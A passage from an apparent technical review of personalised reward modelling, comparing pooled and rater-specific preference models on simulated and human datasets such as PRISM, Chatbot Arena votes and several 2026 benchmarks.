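| Reward features (32) | 90 | 79.0% |

With ten adaptation examples, the reward-feature model beat the pooled model by eight points. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 of the 8,192 possible raters, so even someone who knows the 13 properties could not identify a rater with certainty from them. Most of the further improvement came by 30 examples. The 99% interval at 30 examples is plus or minus 7.9 points, so the later rise to 90 examples could be due to chance.

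The non-linear models did worse than the pooled one even with 100 examples per rater. They follow a design by Park and colleagues in which several network layers are fitted at the same time as the new raters' weights. Barreto and colleagues suspect that these models had too many parameters for so little data. Added expressiveness reduced reliability here, although Barreto and colleagues did not search extensively for better training settings.

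Fitting a new final layer on the pooled model's features gained almost nothing. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing raters miss what raters disagree about. They may be right, but the new layer also had 1,024 weights per rater, compared with 32 in the reward-feature model, and ten examples are very few for fitting either. Testing a pooled model with only 32 features would show whether the way the features were learned or the number of weights mattered.

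Barreto and colleagues also gave ten of a simulated rater's past choices to two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and asked them to predict the next one. Both performed at about chance. When the rater's choices instead depended only on GPT-4's helpfulness ratings, Gemini was right 63.4% of the time without examples and 62.0% with ten. The models apparently applied their own standard of quality and did not use the examples. Current models may use examples better.

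### How disagreement and the number of raters changed the result

The pooled model's 62.6% was probably close to the best any pooled model could do. If the 13 properties varied equally and independently between responses, the best possible pooled accuracy would be about 64% at p = 0.7 (a rough calculation that is not in the paper). At p = 0.5 it would be exactly 50%, because for every rater there is an equally likely one with the opposite tastes.

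As Barreto and colleagues made raters more alike, the pooled model and the reward-feature model both improved, but the pooled model improved more. With at least 32 learned features, the reward-feature model's accuracy hardly depended on how much raters disagreed. Distinguishing between raters therefore helped less when they agreed more, as the theory predicts.

The standard set-up has much more disagreement than typical human data. By the same rough calculation, two raters at p = 0.7 disagree on about 45% of pairs, while the InstructGPT labelers disagreed on 27%, and some of that was surely error. Matching the labelers' rate would require a p of about 0.9, at which the best pooled model could reach about 83%. The eight-point gain at p = 0.7 is therefore a poor guide to the gain developers should expect with human data.

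Increasing the number of training raters from 20 to 100 improved accuracy on new raters, but error on the training raters tended to rise because the model had to fit more people at once. Testing only on the training raters would have suggested that recruiting more people was harmful. However, the experiment does not isolate the value of additional people, because Barreto and colleagues kept the number of judgements per rater roughly constant, so the total data also grew fivefold.

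Another experiment used new raters from a different population from the training raters, as might happen if a company's annotators were unlike its users. Both models lost accuracy, but the pooled model lost much more. The reward-feature model can use a new rater's own answers to correct for the difference, if its features cover the new tastes.

In the standard set-up, each training rater supplied about 3,200 judgements, while the new raters in Raj's PRISM test had about 19 pairs each. Features that a model can learn from 3,200 perfectly consistent answers per person may not be learnable from human data.

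### Reward models as raters

Simulated raters can be made less artificial by deriving them from human data. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and eight responses to each from leading language models of the time. Ten publicly available reward models scored every response. A simulated rater's reward for a response is a weighted average of those ten scores:

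r = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₁₀R₁₀

The weights are random draws from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are non-negative and add up to one. The distribution's parameter α controls how evenly the weight is spread. When α is very small, nearly all of a rater's weight falls on one reward model, so there are in effect only ten kinds of rater. When α is large, every rater is close to the average of the ten models. Zollo and colleagues used α = 0.05 in their main experiments.

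These raters disagree more than those produced by persona prompting, which asks a model to judge as if it were a person with a given description. A majority of the 1,000 simulated raters agreed on the best of the eight responses for only about half the prompts, compared with nearly 90% of prompts under persona prompting.

Zollo and colleagues also compared their raters' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of the US public. The raters scored 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. This is weak evidence of realism, because the early OpenAI model ada scored about 0.82 with several demographic groups, while the far more capable text-davinci-003 scored about 0.70. The measure also compares populations rather than individuals, so it cannot show that any simulated rater combines tastes as a real person does. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their raters faithfully depict human behaviour.

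The construction suits some models better than others. Every rater has a consistent ranking, and ten features are enough to reproduce every ranking exactly. The weights also satisfy the constraint that *LoRe* imposes, so *LoRe* has the right form for these data. This affects how to interpret later work that uses raters from *PersonalLLM*, such as Dong and colleagues' comparison of eight personalisation methods.

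Barreto and colleagues treated each reward model as a separate rater. They used eight reward models for UltraFeedback and the ten from *PersonalLLM*, trained on all but one, and adapted to the remaining one with 50 examples. In most cases, the reward-feature model matched or significantly beat both the pooled model and the model with a new final layer.

Pairs on which two or fewer of the eight raters dissented were removed before training, so only splits of five to three or four to four could remain. A model that predicts the majority's choice can therefore be right for at most five of the eight raters, or 62.5%. If the even splits stayed in, they put the pooled model at a further disadvantage. Leaving out one rater from a four-to-four split leaves three who agree with that rater and four who disagree, so the majority in the training data is always wrong about the rater being tested. The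 result shows that distinguishing raters helps on contested pairs, but not how much it would help on ordinary pairs, where these reward models mostly agree.

Barreto and colleagues also compared their reward-feature model with the latent-variable model from Poddar and colleagues, using four simulated raters who each cared about one of the UltraFeedback ratings. The reward-feature model scored 61.61%, and Poddar and colleagues had reported 61.49% for theirs. The protocols differed slightly. Poddar and colleagues drew a new set of two to eight examples for each test comparison, while Barreto and colleagues reused the same set for many comparisons. The similar scores suggest that the more flexible latent-variable model had no advantage on these raters, but all four were in the training data, so the result doesn't show how the models compare on new raters.

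### Adding noise

The simulated raters in these personalisation experiments never contradict themselves, so their noise ceiling is 100%. Human raters would reduce the measured gains even if the models learned equally well. Under the noise model behind that ceiling, in which a rater reports a settled preference with probability q, a model that predicts settled preferences with accuracy a will match the recorded choices at a rate of

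aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

The gap between two models is therefore multiplied by 2q − 1. The reward-feature model's eight-point advantage would become 6.4 points with q = 0.9 and 4.8 points with q = 0.8. The models would also learn less well than from error-free labels, because even at q = 0.9 the chance that all ten of a new rater's adaptation examples are correct is 35%.

Sun and colleagues varied the noise directly, though only for scalar, pooled models. They treated "golden" reward models as the source of true preferences and introduced errors when labelling pairs of responses. The probability of a correct label followed the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the difference between the two golden rewards times β, a number that sets the labeller's skill. Pairs with similar rewards therefore received more wrong labels. Across six values of β, the share of wrong labels ranged from 5% to 38%. The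 study included more than 12,000 runs, which combined these values with four dataset sizes, six base language models, two prompt collections, three ways of choosing pairs, three reward models and five random seeds.

The experiments compared the Bradley-Terry objective with a simpler one that ignores which responses were paired. The simpler approach labels each response as a winner or a loser, trains an ordinary classifier to tell them apart, and uses the classifier's score as the reward. Sun and colleagues argue that this is enough for choosing good responses, since a reward model only needs to rank them correctly, not estimate exact probabilities.

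Bradley-Terry did better than the classifiers when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers held up better as errors increased, and with 28% to 30% of labels wrong, they did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

The Bradley-Terry model was based on the correct assumption about the noise but still performed worse than a method that discarded information. When labels are noisy, a correct model of the data is not necessarily the most reliable one.

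Sun and colleagues used one default setting for each method, and better tuning might have changed the methods' ranking. They also had each reward model pick the best of 500 responses and recorded the golden reward of its choice, instead of measuring pair accuracy. This measure depends heavily on how the reward model scores a few extreme responses.

Changing which responses the labeller compared had a larger and more general benefit. Comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The advantage was greatest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and it largely disappeared when each pair contained the best and worst of ten responses. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in golden reward, so the simulated labeller makes fewer mistakes when comparing them.

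A golden reward model can score a poem and a tax calculation on the same scale, and in this simulation only the difference between the scores affects the error rate. A human rater might find that comparison harder than choosing between two poems, or even meaningless.

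## Tests on recorded human judgements

When researchers construct preferences, they choose how many cycles and how much disagreement to include. Human judgements may contain much less of either, in which case a more expressive model needs more data and predicts no better.

### How often people's choices form cycles

Majority preferences in a large group can fit a single ranking. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities, two at a time, as places to spend a semester. The majorities on all 15 pairs fit one order: London, Paris, St. Gallen, Barcelona, Milan, Stockholm. If a coin toss had decided each pair, all 15 results would fit a single order only 2.2% of the time.

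The fitted scalar model still gets one majority wrong. It ranks Barcelona marginally above St. Gallen, although students preferred St. Gallen by 144 to 134. This happens because each university's score also depends on its results against the other four. A scalar model can therefore miss a narrow majority even when the data contain no cycle.

*A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) counts cycles in several public datasets. Any three items can form a cycle in either of two directions, and the table gives the share of these possible cycles that appeared in the data. The table also gives the pair accuracy of a Bradley-Terry model and of the paper's own model, which allows cycles.

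| Data | Items | Comparisons per pair | Possible cycles present | Bradley-Terry | Model with cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, short menu | 10 | 2,222 | 0% | 65.49% | 65.51% |
| Sushi, long menu | 100 | 5 | 26.87% | 65.82% | 65.93% |
| Jokes | 100 | 180 | 1.77% | 62.36% | 62.43% |
| Election | 16 | 369 | 0.44% | 65.31% | 65.35% |

Cycles were absent where each pair had over 2,000 comparisons and most common where each pair had about five. Noise would produce this pattern, since the less popular of two items often wins most of five comparisons by luck, and the cycle counts include no correction for noise. The long menu's figure is also too high to come from majority cycles alone, because clear majorities among 100 items can contain at most 12.9% of the possible cycles. Random majorities would contain 12.5%. The excess probably comes from ties.

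Allowing cycles raised accuracy by between 0.02 and 0.11 points, less than the margin of error reported for any of these scores. The test also favoured the more expressive model. Duan and colleagues divided the individual comparisons at random, so the training data usually included other people's choices on the pair being tested.

### Cycles in votes on chatbots

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, corrected for noise. He used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare responses from two anonymous language models. He dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Xing converted each pair's win rate to log-odds, found the best-fitting ranking, and measured the share of the squared log-odds that the ranking could not represent. This cyclic share was 4.2%. In simulated votes that followed a ranking exactly, noise alone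 produced an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and the share reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of simulations.

The cyclic part is therefore probably real, but it is small. After allowing for noise, Xing estimates that a ranking loses 0.0013 bits per vote. A ranking would lose about that much if its predicted probabilities were typically 2 percentage points off. By the earlier break-even formula, estimating each pair separately would beat a ranking only with roughly 500 votes per pair, and these pairs had about 200. (The formula assumes that people compare every pair equally often, which they did not do here, so this is only a rough guide.)

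Votes between language models are also only indirect evidence about responses. If one model is best at code, another at poetry and a third at advice, their overall results could form a cycle because different match-ups happened to use different prompts. A scalar reward model takes the prompt as input, so it could predict all of those votes. Xing points out that pooling prompts and raters can create cyclic patterns, and he found the largest excess among coding prompts.

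In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested whether more expressive preference models predict new votes better than Bradley-Terry, using 1.8 million Arena votes comparing 129 language models. In separate tests, they held out a random fifth of the votes, all votes on a fifth of the language-model pairs, and the most recent votes. The more expressive models included a general preference model and a model with a separate scale for each pair. None improved on Bradley-Terry by more than 0.0002 nats per vote, out of a total loss of about 1.05. On pairs of language models absent from training, they did worse than Bradley-Terry.

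A much smaller correction by Bakshi and colleagues did better. They noticed that votes between closely related language models, such as two versions of one model, are more lopsided than a ranking implies. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against other opponents implied 60.3%. The correction multiplies the difference in the two models' scores by a factor that depends on how they are related. The estimated factors were 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company.

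This correction added six parameters and reduced the loss on randomly held-out votes by 0.00096 nats. Better prediction of ties accounted for 0.00091 nats of that reduction, and this gain would not help a preference model trained only on decisive choices. When Bakshi and colleagues fitted the correction to older votes and applied it unchanged to new releases, the improvement in win probabilities was too small to establish.

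The correction involves no cycles, because multiplying a difference in scores by a positive number never changes which language model is predicted to win. The majorities therefore still fit a ranking. However, the log-odds no longer add up along a chain of comparisons, which may account for some of the cyclic share that Xing measured. Xing attributes that share to voters paying less attention to some differences than to others. Such inattention would make hard-to-distinguish models look closer than they are, but votes between related models are unusually decisive.

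### Little evidence about cycles among responses

Most preference datasets cannot show whether people's preferences among responses to one prompt are cyclic. If each response appears in only one comparison, the comparisons cannot form a cycle. In datasets such as PRISM, people score every response and researchers convert the scores to pairs. Pairs derived from scores cannot form a cycle either, even if the person's choices between two responses at a time would have.

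Cycles can be counted in the designers' judgements in *TASTE*, which showed no sign of more cycles than random rankings would produce. AI judges are easier to test because they will judge every pair. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of long answers to questions, GPT-4o's choices formed cycles in 4.7% of the triples tested, Llama 4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. These rates measure the AI judges' consistency, not how often people's preferences are cyclic.

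Some developers remove cycles before training. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looks for groups of similar comparisons that contradict one another, then corrects or down-weights the labels that conflict with a reward model aligned with human judgements. The developers then train a Bradley-Terry model on the cleaned data. Cleaning should improve reliability if most cycles are mistakes. But if some cycles are real preferences, cleaning removes the evidence that a general preference model would need, and a test on the cleaned data would favour the Bradley-Terry model.

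### Adding cyclic terms only where the data support them

Statisticians have developed methods that start from a ranking and add only a few cyclic terms.

Singh and Davidov build the cyclic part out of cycles of three items. Ten items have 120 such cycles but only 36 independent dimensions of cyclic preference, so different sets of cycles can produce the same pattern. For instance, a cycle among items 2, 3 and 4 is also a combination of three cycles that all pass through item 1. The method searches for the smallest set, adding one cycle at a time. Singh and Davidov prove that, with enough data and under certain conditions, it finds the correct cycles. Their main analysis covers comparisons that measure how much better one item is than another, rather than only which one is chosen.

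Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) use simple win-loss data in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. Their model places a horseshoe prior on the cyclic terms, which shrinks most of them almost to zero but leaves strongly supported ones nearly unchanged. Known attributes of a pair can explain part of a cycle, and the prior applies to what remains. The model also estimates the probability that a ranking exists. Okahara and colleagues recovered the cyclic part accurately in simulations and applied the model to dominance contests between animals, so its value for human judgements is untested.

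Both methods learn about a fixed set of items from comparisons among them, which suits a leaderboard better than a reward model, since a reward model has to score responses that no one has compared. The closest test on chatbots is in Bakshi and colleagues' study, where a model with a separate scale for each pair and a penalty to discourage unsupported departures from a ranking gained almost nothing. Their six-parameter correction worked better because it used information from outside the votes to decide where a ranking was likely to fail.

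### Eight methods on three datasets

The evidence that raters differ is stronger, but much of it comes from simulated raters. Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets, of which only Reddit TL;DR, where people compared summaries of Reddit posts, contains human judgements. P-SOUPS uses simulated raters with opposing instructions about expertise, informativeness and style, and the study's version of PersonalLLM treats eight reward models as raters.

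| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 6 simulated | 8 reward models | 5 people |
| Dataset size | 53,000 | 333,000 | 179,000 |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs where at least 30% dissent | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| How often each rater sides with the majority | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |

The methods ranged from a pooled reward model to a separate one for each rater. Three methods fell between these: a shared model given the rater's ID in its prompt, the latent-variable model from Poddar and colleagues, and a "personalised reward model" that learns a vector for each rater while training on all raters' preferences. Another method added three of the rater's past choices to a language model's prompt.

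The personalised reward model was the most accurate on all three datasets, and separate models came second. Sharing data between raters improved on separate models by up to 6%. Where raters disagreed strongly, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%. More training data generally helped, but on P-SOUPS, the model that read rater IDs failed to learn the opposing tastes and did not improve as the dataset grew.

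On Reddit TL;DR, the only human data in the comparison, knowing who was judging made little difference. Every method performed about equally well except the one that added past choices to the prompt.

The raters may have had similar tastes. If five people had the same preferences but each made a mistake on 17% of pairs, and all five judged every pair, each would side with the majority about 84% of the time, which is in the middle of the observed range. Dong and colleagues had no repeated judgements with which to check this possibility.

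The five also contributed the most annotations to the dataset. The result suggests that personalisation helps little when people like them do a narrow task, but it is weak evidence about chatbot users with different backgrounds and requests.

Sharing data across raters improved accuracy on average but reduced it for the most unusual PersonalLLM rater, who agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. A separate model predicted this rater well, the pooled model did badly, and the personalised reward model fell in between.

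Those results concern raters whose choices were in the training data. Dong and colleagues tested new raters only on PersonalLLM, with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from each. The best method was group preference optimisation (GPO), which trains a small network to predict a rater's preferences from a few examples and needs no further training for a new rater. Its accuracy approached that of separate models trained on the full data, although it had not improved with more data on P-SOUPS. Using the reward model of the most similar known rater worked only slightly better than using the pooled model.

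These new raters were simulated. Thirty comparisons may work much less well for human raters, whose choices are noisier and whose tastes may differ more from those of the training raters.

### Losses on safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues also checked whether fitting individual preferences damaged a reward model's other abilities. They took a model already trained to recognise safe and well-reasoned responses, fine-tuned it separately on each rater's choices, and tested it on RewardBench. Fine-tuning on PersonalLLM or P-SOUPS made it much better at predicting the rater's choices but reduced its safety and reasoning scores by up to 20%. Fine-tuning on Reddit TL;DR barely changed its predictions or its safety and reasoning scores.

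A rater's choices between two styles of writing contain little information about which response is dangerous or contains a faulty proof, and fine-tuning on those choices can overwrite what a preference model has learned about both. The model may therefore become a worse guide for training even as it gets better at predicting its raters.

Part of the loss may not come from distinguishing raters, because the comparison is with the reward model before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a pooled model on the same choices could also cause a loss. If that loss were as large, the narrow data would be the cause, and mixing in safety and reasoning examples might prevent it.

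### PRISM and the calibration of individual raters

PRISM covers far more people than Reddit TL;DR. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and filled in a survey about themselves before talking to chatbots. The conversations emphasised values and controversial topics. Participants saw up to four responses at a time, drawn from 21 language models available in late 2023, and scored each out of 100. Because every participant has a stable ID, researchers can follow one person's judgements across several conversations.

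Raj ran two tests on PRISM, each holding out different data. In one, he trained a pooled reward model on 21,474 comparisons from 1,113 participants and tested it on the other 278, so both the raters and the prompts were new. It predicted 64.00% of their choices correctly. A model about a fourteenth of the size scored roughly three percentage points lower.

In the other test, Raj used the reward model's output to predict the scores people gave to single responses. He adjusted the output with a straight line, fitting one line to everybody's scores together and a separate line to each rater's own, and tested each line on scores left out of the fit. All 1,394 raters in this test had supplied other scores for fitting, so it measures seen-rater generalisation. The errors below are root mean squared errors on the 100-point scale.

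| Adjustment | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Distinguishing raters reduced the error by 1.79 points, and shrinkage removed another 0.40. Together they reduced the error by 8.58%, with a 95% interval from 7.59% to 9.42%. Shrinkage beat the unshrunk lines for 77% of raters, as the theory predicts when many raters supply little data.

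Most of this gain came from learning how generous each person is with points. Adjusting only the offset of each rater's line reduced the error by 7.46%. Adjusting the offsets still reduced the error after Raj permuted the reward scores to remove any information about the responses. This is because the offsets can capture that one person typically gives 80 points and another 50 without any information about what either of them likes.

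Offsets cancel when the model compares two responses, so the gain from them cannot improve predictions of which one the person will choose. Adjusting the slopes as well added about one percentage point, but only with real reward scores. Pair accuracy stayed at 68.34% because positive slopes do not reorder responses.

(That figure is higher than 64.00% probably because the calibration test includes the 1,113 people whose comparisons trained the reward model.)

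The log loss on comparisons improved, but a minority of raters accounted for the gain, and the median comparison hardly changed. Raj attributes the gain to raters with unusual offsets, but offsets cancel in a comparison, so it must come from the slopes.

Stricter tests gave smaller gains. When Raj fitted the lines to each person's earlier scores and predicted the later ones, the error fell by 7.55%. When he instead left whole conversations out of the fitting, it fell by 5.88%, so nearly a third of the original gain depended on fitting to other scores from the same conversation.

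On MultiPref, where people state how strongly they prefer one of two responses instead of scoring each separately, shrinkage reduced the error by only 0.47%. A formula fitted to a small sample had predicted 17.96%. Raj attributes the overestimate to the formula's assumption that ratings follow a normal distribution. A small gain would also be expected if most of the improvement on other datasets comes from differences in how generously people score, because generosity has little influence on a direct comparison.

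Demographic information could not replace each rater's own data. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained the fitted lines. Only gender had a clear relationship with the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

### PersonalRewardBench

*SynthesizeMe!* introduced PersonalRewardBench, which tests whether models can predict individual choices between responses. The benchmark contains difficult comparisons that seem to depend on personal taste, drawn from 131 Chatbot Arena users and 720 PRISM participants. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare several rater-specific models with a pooled Bradley-Terry model. The table shows pair accuracy in per cent, with Llama 3.1 as the base model.

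| Preference model | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 67.2 | 71.1 | 63.3 | 63.4 |
| GPO | 57.9 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Latent variable | 58.1 | 59.0 | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| Prototype mixture | 57.3 | 59.4 | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| *SynthesizeMe!* with a fine-tuned reward model | 69.8 | 72.1 | 62.8 | 63.7 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 | 73.4 | 65.3 | 66.2 |

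GPO, the latent-variable model and the prototype mixture all scored 4 to 13 points below the pooled model. GPO had been the best method for new raters on PersonalLLM, so its success with consistent simulated raters did not carry over to people. Some of the gap may come from the training data, since the pooled model learned from the benchmark's unfiltered comparisons. Even so, a model that can represent individual tastes is of little use if it is much worse at recognising what most people like.

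*SynthesizeMe!* writes a description of each person from their past choices and adds it to the reward model's prompt. This method scored within about one standard error of the pooled model on PRISM and slightly higher than it on Arena, where the standard errors are about two points.

P-GenRM was the only method that clearly beat the pooled model on PRISM, by 2.1 points with the smaller base model and 2.8 with the larger. This generative reward model reads three of a person's past choices, writes a description of what the person seems to want in the current situation, turns the description into weighted criteria, and scores each response against them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained it first on examples of such reasoning, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for picking the response the person had preferred and for covering the person's stated preferences.

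With only one past choice, P-GenRM's accuracy on Arena fell to 59.8%, and with two it was 64.6%, both below the pooled model's accuracy. Increasing the number of past choices from three to four did not improve accuracy.

Demographic details only slightly improved predictions of people's choices in a preliminary test on part of PRISM. OpenAI's o3 model correctly predicted 62.4% of choices without information about the person, 63.3% with details such as age, education and religion, and 63.2% with the person's self-description. Accuracy was 64.2% when the model was given the person's statement of how they wanted an AI system to respond, and 66.2% when it was also given their ratings of what mattered to them and an inferred description.

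P-GenRM can also repeat its evaluation and average the scores. Using sixteen evaluations based on the person's own history and eight based on similar people's histories raised accuracy to 75.9% on Arena and 68.1% on PRISM. Most of this improvement came from averaging. With the total number of evaluations held fixed, basing half of them on similar people's histories instead of the person's own raised accuracy by between 0.05 and 1.0 points, no more than about one standard error. Eight evaluations based only on similar people's histories scored 66.9% on Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, below the pooled model on both.

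Zhang, Lin and colleagues also grouped the PRISM comparisons into 50 clusters by inferred preferences and gave each cluster equal weight. The larger pooled model's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 60.6%, while P-GenRM's fell only from 65.3% to 65.2%. The pooled model therefore seems to have been less accurate on less common preferences, although the clusters come from P-GenRM's own descriptions and may favour it.

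### What the P-GenRM tests hold out

It is unclear how far the PersonalRewardBench results apply to new raters. The training, validation and test sets are balanced by the number of pairs each person supplied, which suggests that each person appears in only one set. On PRISM, a new person would also bring new prompts. But P-GenRM always receives three of the person's own choices, and these can come from earlier in the same conversation. Raj's results suggest that such familiarity can make prediction easier.

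Zhang, Lin and colleagues explicitly tested P-GenRM on unseen users with LaMP-QA, a collection of Stack Exchange questions with descriptions of what each asker wanted to know. The dataset contains no human choices between responses. Six language models answered each question, and three language models scored the answers against the asker's requirements. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro served in both roles. The researchers summed the scores to rank the six models in each of three subject areas, then measured how closely P-GenRM's rankings matched these. P-GenRM used three past interactions per person and was not trained on LaMP-QA.

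P-GenRM had an average rank correlation of 0.638, compared with 0.619 for the much larger Qwen3-235B and 0.524 for Llama 3.1 8B. With only six language models to rank, the correlation in each subject area can change only in steps of 0.057, and P-GenRM's lead over Qwen3-235B amounts to a single step in one of the three areas. Adding up scores across askers also removes most of the differences between them, so a pooled model could do well by ranking the six on the general quality of their answers, without distinguishing the askers.

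## Benchmarks of released reward models

Most of the comparisons so far involved preference models that researchers trained themselves, often from one base model. Benchmarks of released reward models score finished models from many developers on the same test items. They cover far more models, but any two usually differ in size, base model and training data as well as in form.

Three such benchmarks test whether models account for differences in the responses people want. All three provide any information about a person's preferences as text in the model's input. A scalar, pooled model could therefore get nearly every item right, because its reward can depend on any of that text. The benchmarks measure how well released models use this information, not whether they can represent cycles or keep separate parameters for each rater.

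### Preferences written into the prompt

RMGAP, which Zhou and Li released in May 2026, has 1,097 items on chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each item begins with an existing prompt, such as a request to define armed robbery. Language models write four responses to it, each in a style defined by its formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each of these five dimensions has five levels, and any two of the four styles differ by at least eight levels in total.

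A language model then reads all four responses and writes a new prompt for each, describing a situation where that response fits best. In the armed robbery item, one prompt comes from someone drafting legal documents who needs a precise definition, and another from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Each of the four prompts also has two paraphrases, so an item has 12 prompts in total.

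Each response is right for a quarter of the prompts and wrong for the rest. A model that ranked the responses in the same order regardless of the prompt would therefore have perfect ranking consistency but get exactly half the pairs right, whether it ranked long answers, formal ones or its own highest. The two models trained by DPO came close to this pattern, with pair accuracies of 54% and 55% and consistencies of 56% and 59%.

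### Equal accuracy, unequal consistency

The table shows RMGAP scores in per cent for models that score responses in different ways.

| Model | Method | Pair accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar reward | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3-235B | Ranks all four together | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ranks all four together | 67.83 | 46.75 | 10.08 |
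| Qwen3-235B | Marks each out of ten | 58.08 | 34.61 | 40.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Marks each out of ten | 52.51 | 29.15 | 42.26 |
| Random ranking | | 50 | 25 | 0.2 |

The scalar Skywork model and the list-ranking Qwen3-235B have the same pair accuracy, but rephrasing the request changes the scalar model's ranking in 42% of cases and the list-ranking model's in 84%. Pair accuracy does not measure this sensitivity to wording.

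The two models' errors also need different remedies. If a model is right 70% of the time on each of three phrasings and its errors are independent, a majority vote over the three will be right 78% of the time. If it makes the same errors on every phrasing, the vote will still be right only 70% of the time. The list-ranking model's error seems to contain more variance and the scalar model's more bias, so averaging repeated rankings might make the list-ranking model more accurate than the scalar one, though it would take much more computation.

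The consistency figures probably exaggerate the effect of wording. Zhou and Li shuffle the four responses before showing them to a list-ranking model, so some of the changes in ranking may come from the new order. A scalar model scores each response alone, so the order cannot affect it. Consistency also depends on how the model ranks the three wrong responses, about which the prompt may give no guidance, so a model that picked the same best response every time could still count as inconsistent.

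This comparison does not isolate the effect of expressiveness. Qwen3-235B has about 29 times as many parameters as the Skywork model, but it is a general language model following a judging prompt, while the Skywork model was trained on preference data. Qwen3-235B is also prompted to consider relevance and factual accuracy, although the responses differ mainly in style.

Testing Qwen3-235B with two ways of judging responses removes differences in size and training from the comparison. When it ranked the responses together instead of scoring them one at a time, its pair accuracy rose by 12 points and its consistency fell by 24. DeepSeek-V3.2 also became more accurate and less consistent. But scores out of ten produce many ties, which count as errors, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from breaking ties.

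### Personal needs, with the person left out

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a different test from PersonalRewardBench, starts from needs that people expressed themselves. Its 2,830 questions come from LaMP-QA, the Stack Exchange collection used earlier to test P-GenRM. According to *Pathways of Thoughts* (2025), each asker wrote an account of what they needed. Each question has a rubric, which *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes as the key aspects extracted from that account. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covers the rubric and another that deliberately avoids it.

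Five annotators scored the answers from 1 to 5, and criticised answers were rewritten. The preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 on the rubric and the rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5. Ma and colleagues conclude that the two sets differ only in how well they suit the person, but the rejected answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so a model could often pick the right answer from general quality alone.

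For the main results, Ma and colleagues withheld all information about the asker, so the scores show how often a model can choose the right answer without knowing who asked. The best score in any subject area was 75.94%, by Gemini-3-Flash on lifestyle questions. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of common function words reached 65%. Paraphrasing the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points, so their accuracy probably depends little on exact wording.

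Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy rose to 98–99% when it was given the rubric. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap of over 20 points to personal preferences that general models miss. But the rubric is close to an answer key, since the preferred answer was written to satisfy it. The result confirms that the labels are consistent, but it does not show that a model could infer the rubric from someone's earlier questions.

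Adding those earlier questions directly to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned the questions into a list of likely needs, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level.

### Larger models and personalised models

Larger models were not consistently more accurate. Averaged over the three subject areas, InternLM2 reward models scored 54% with 1.8 billion parameters, 71% with 7 billion and 66% with 20 billion. GPT-5.1 scored below the 7-billion-parameter model in every area, although only the eight-point gap on society and culture was clearly larger than the margin of error. Ma and colleagues argue that personalisation needs specialised training rather than scale. Another possible explanation is that the questions leave out information about the asker's needs, which a larger model cannot recover.

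Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned a Bradley-Terry model and four personalised methods on data from Chatbot Arena users. The table gives the average accuracy of each in per cent, with and without a description of the user.

| Method | Llama 3B, without | Llama 3B, with | Llama 8B, without | Llama 8B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4 | 68.5 | 59.2 | 61.1 |
| GPO | 64.0 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
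| Latent variable | 54.9 | 56.3 | 64.2 | 66.6 |
| Prototype mixture | 58.6 | 52.7 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| *SynthesizeMe!* | 69.3 | 67.1 | 60.2 | 59.9 |

With the smaller base model, Bradley-Terry beat every personalised method. With the larger one, GPO and the latent-variable model beat Bradley-Terry, mainly because Bradley-Terry's score fell by 11 points without the description and by 7 with it. Such a large fall suggests a problem with training the larger model rather than an advantage of personalisation. None of the fine-tuned models beat the general InternLM2 model with 7 billion parameters, which averaged 70.9%.

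These results are weak evidence of how well the personalised methods work when they have suitable data. The benchmark has one question per person and no past choices, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt the methods to work from descriptions. The models also learned from chatbot users but predicted what suited Stack Exchange users.

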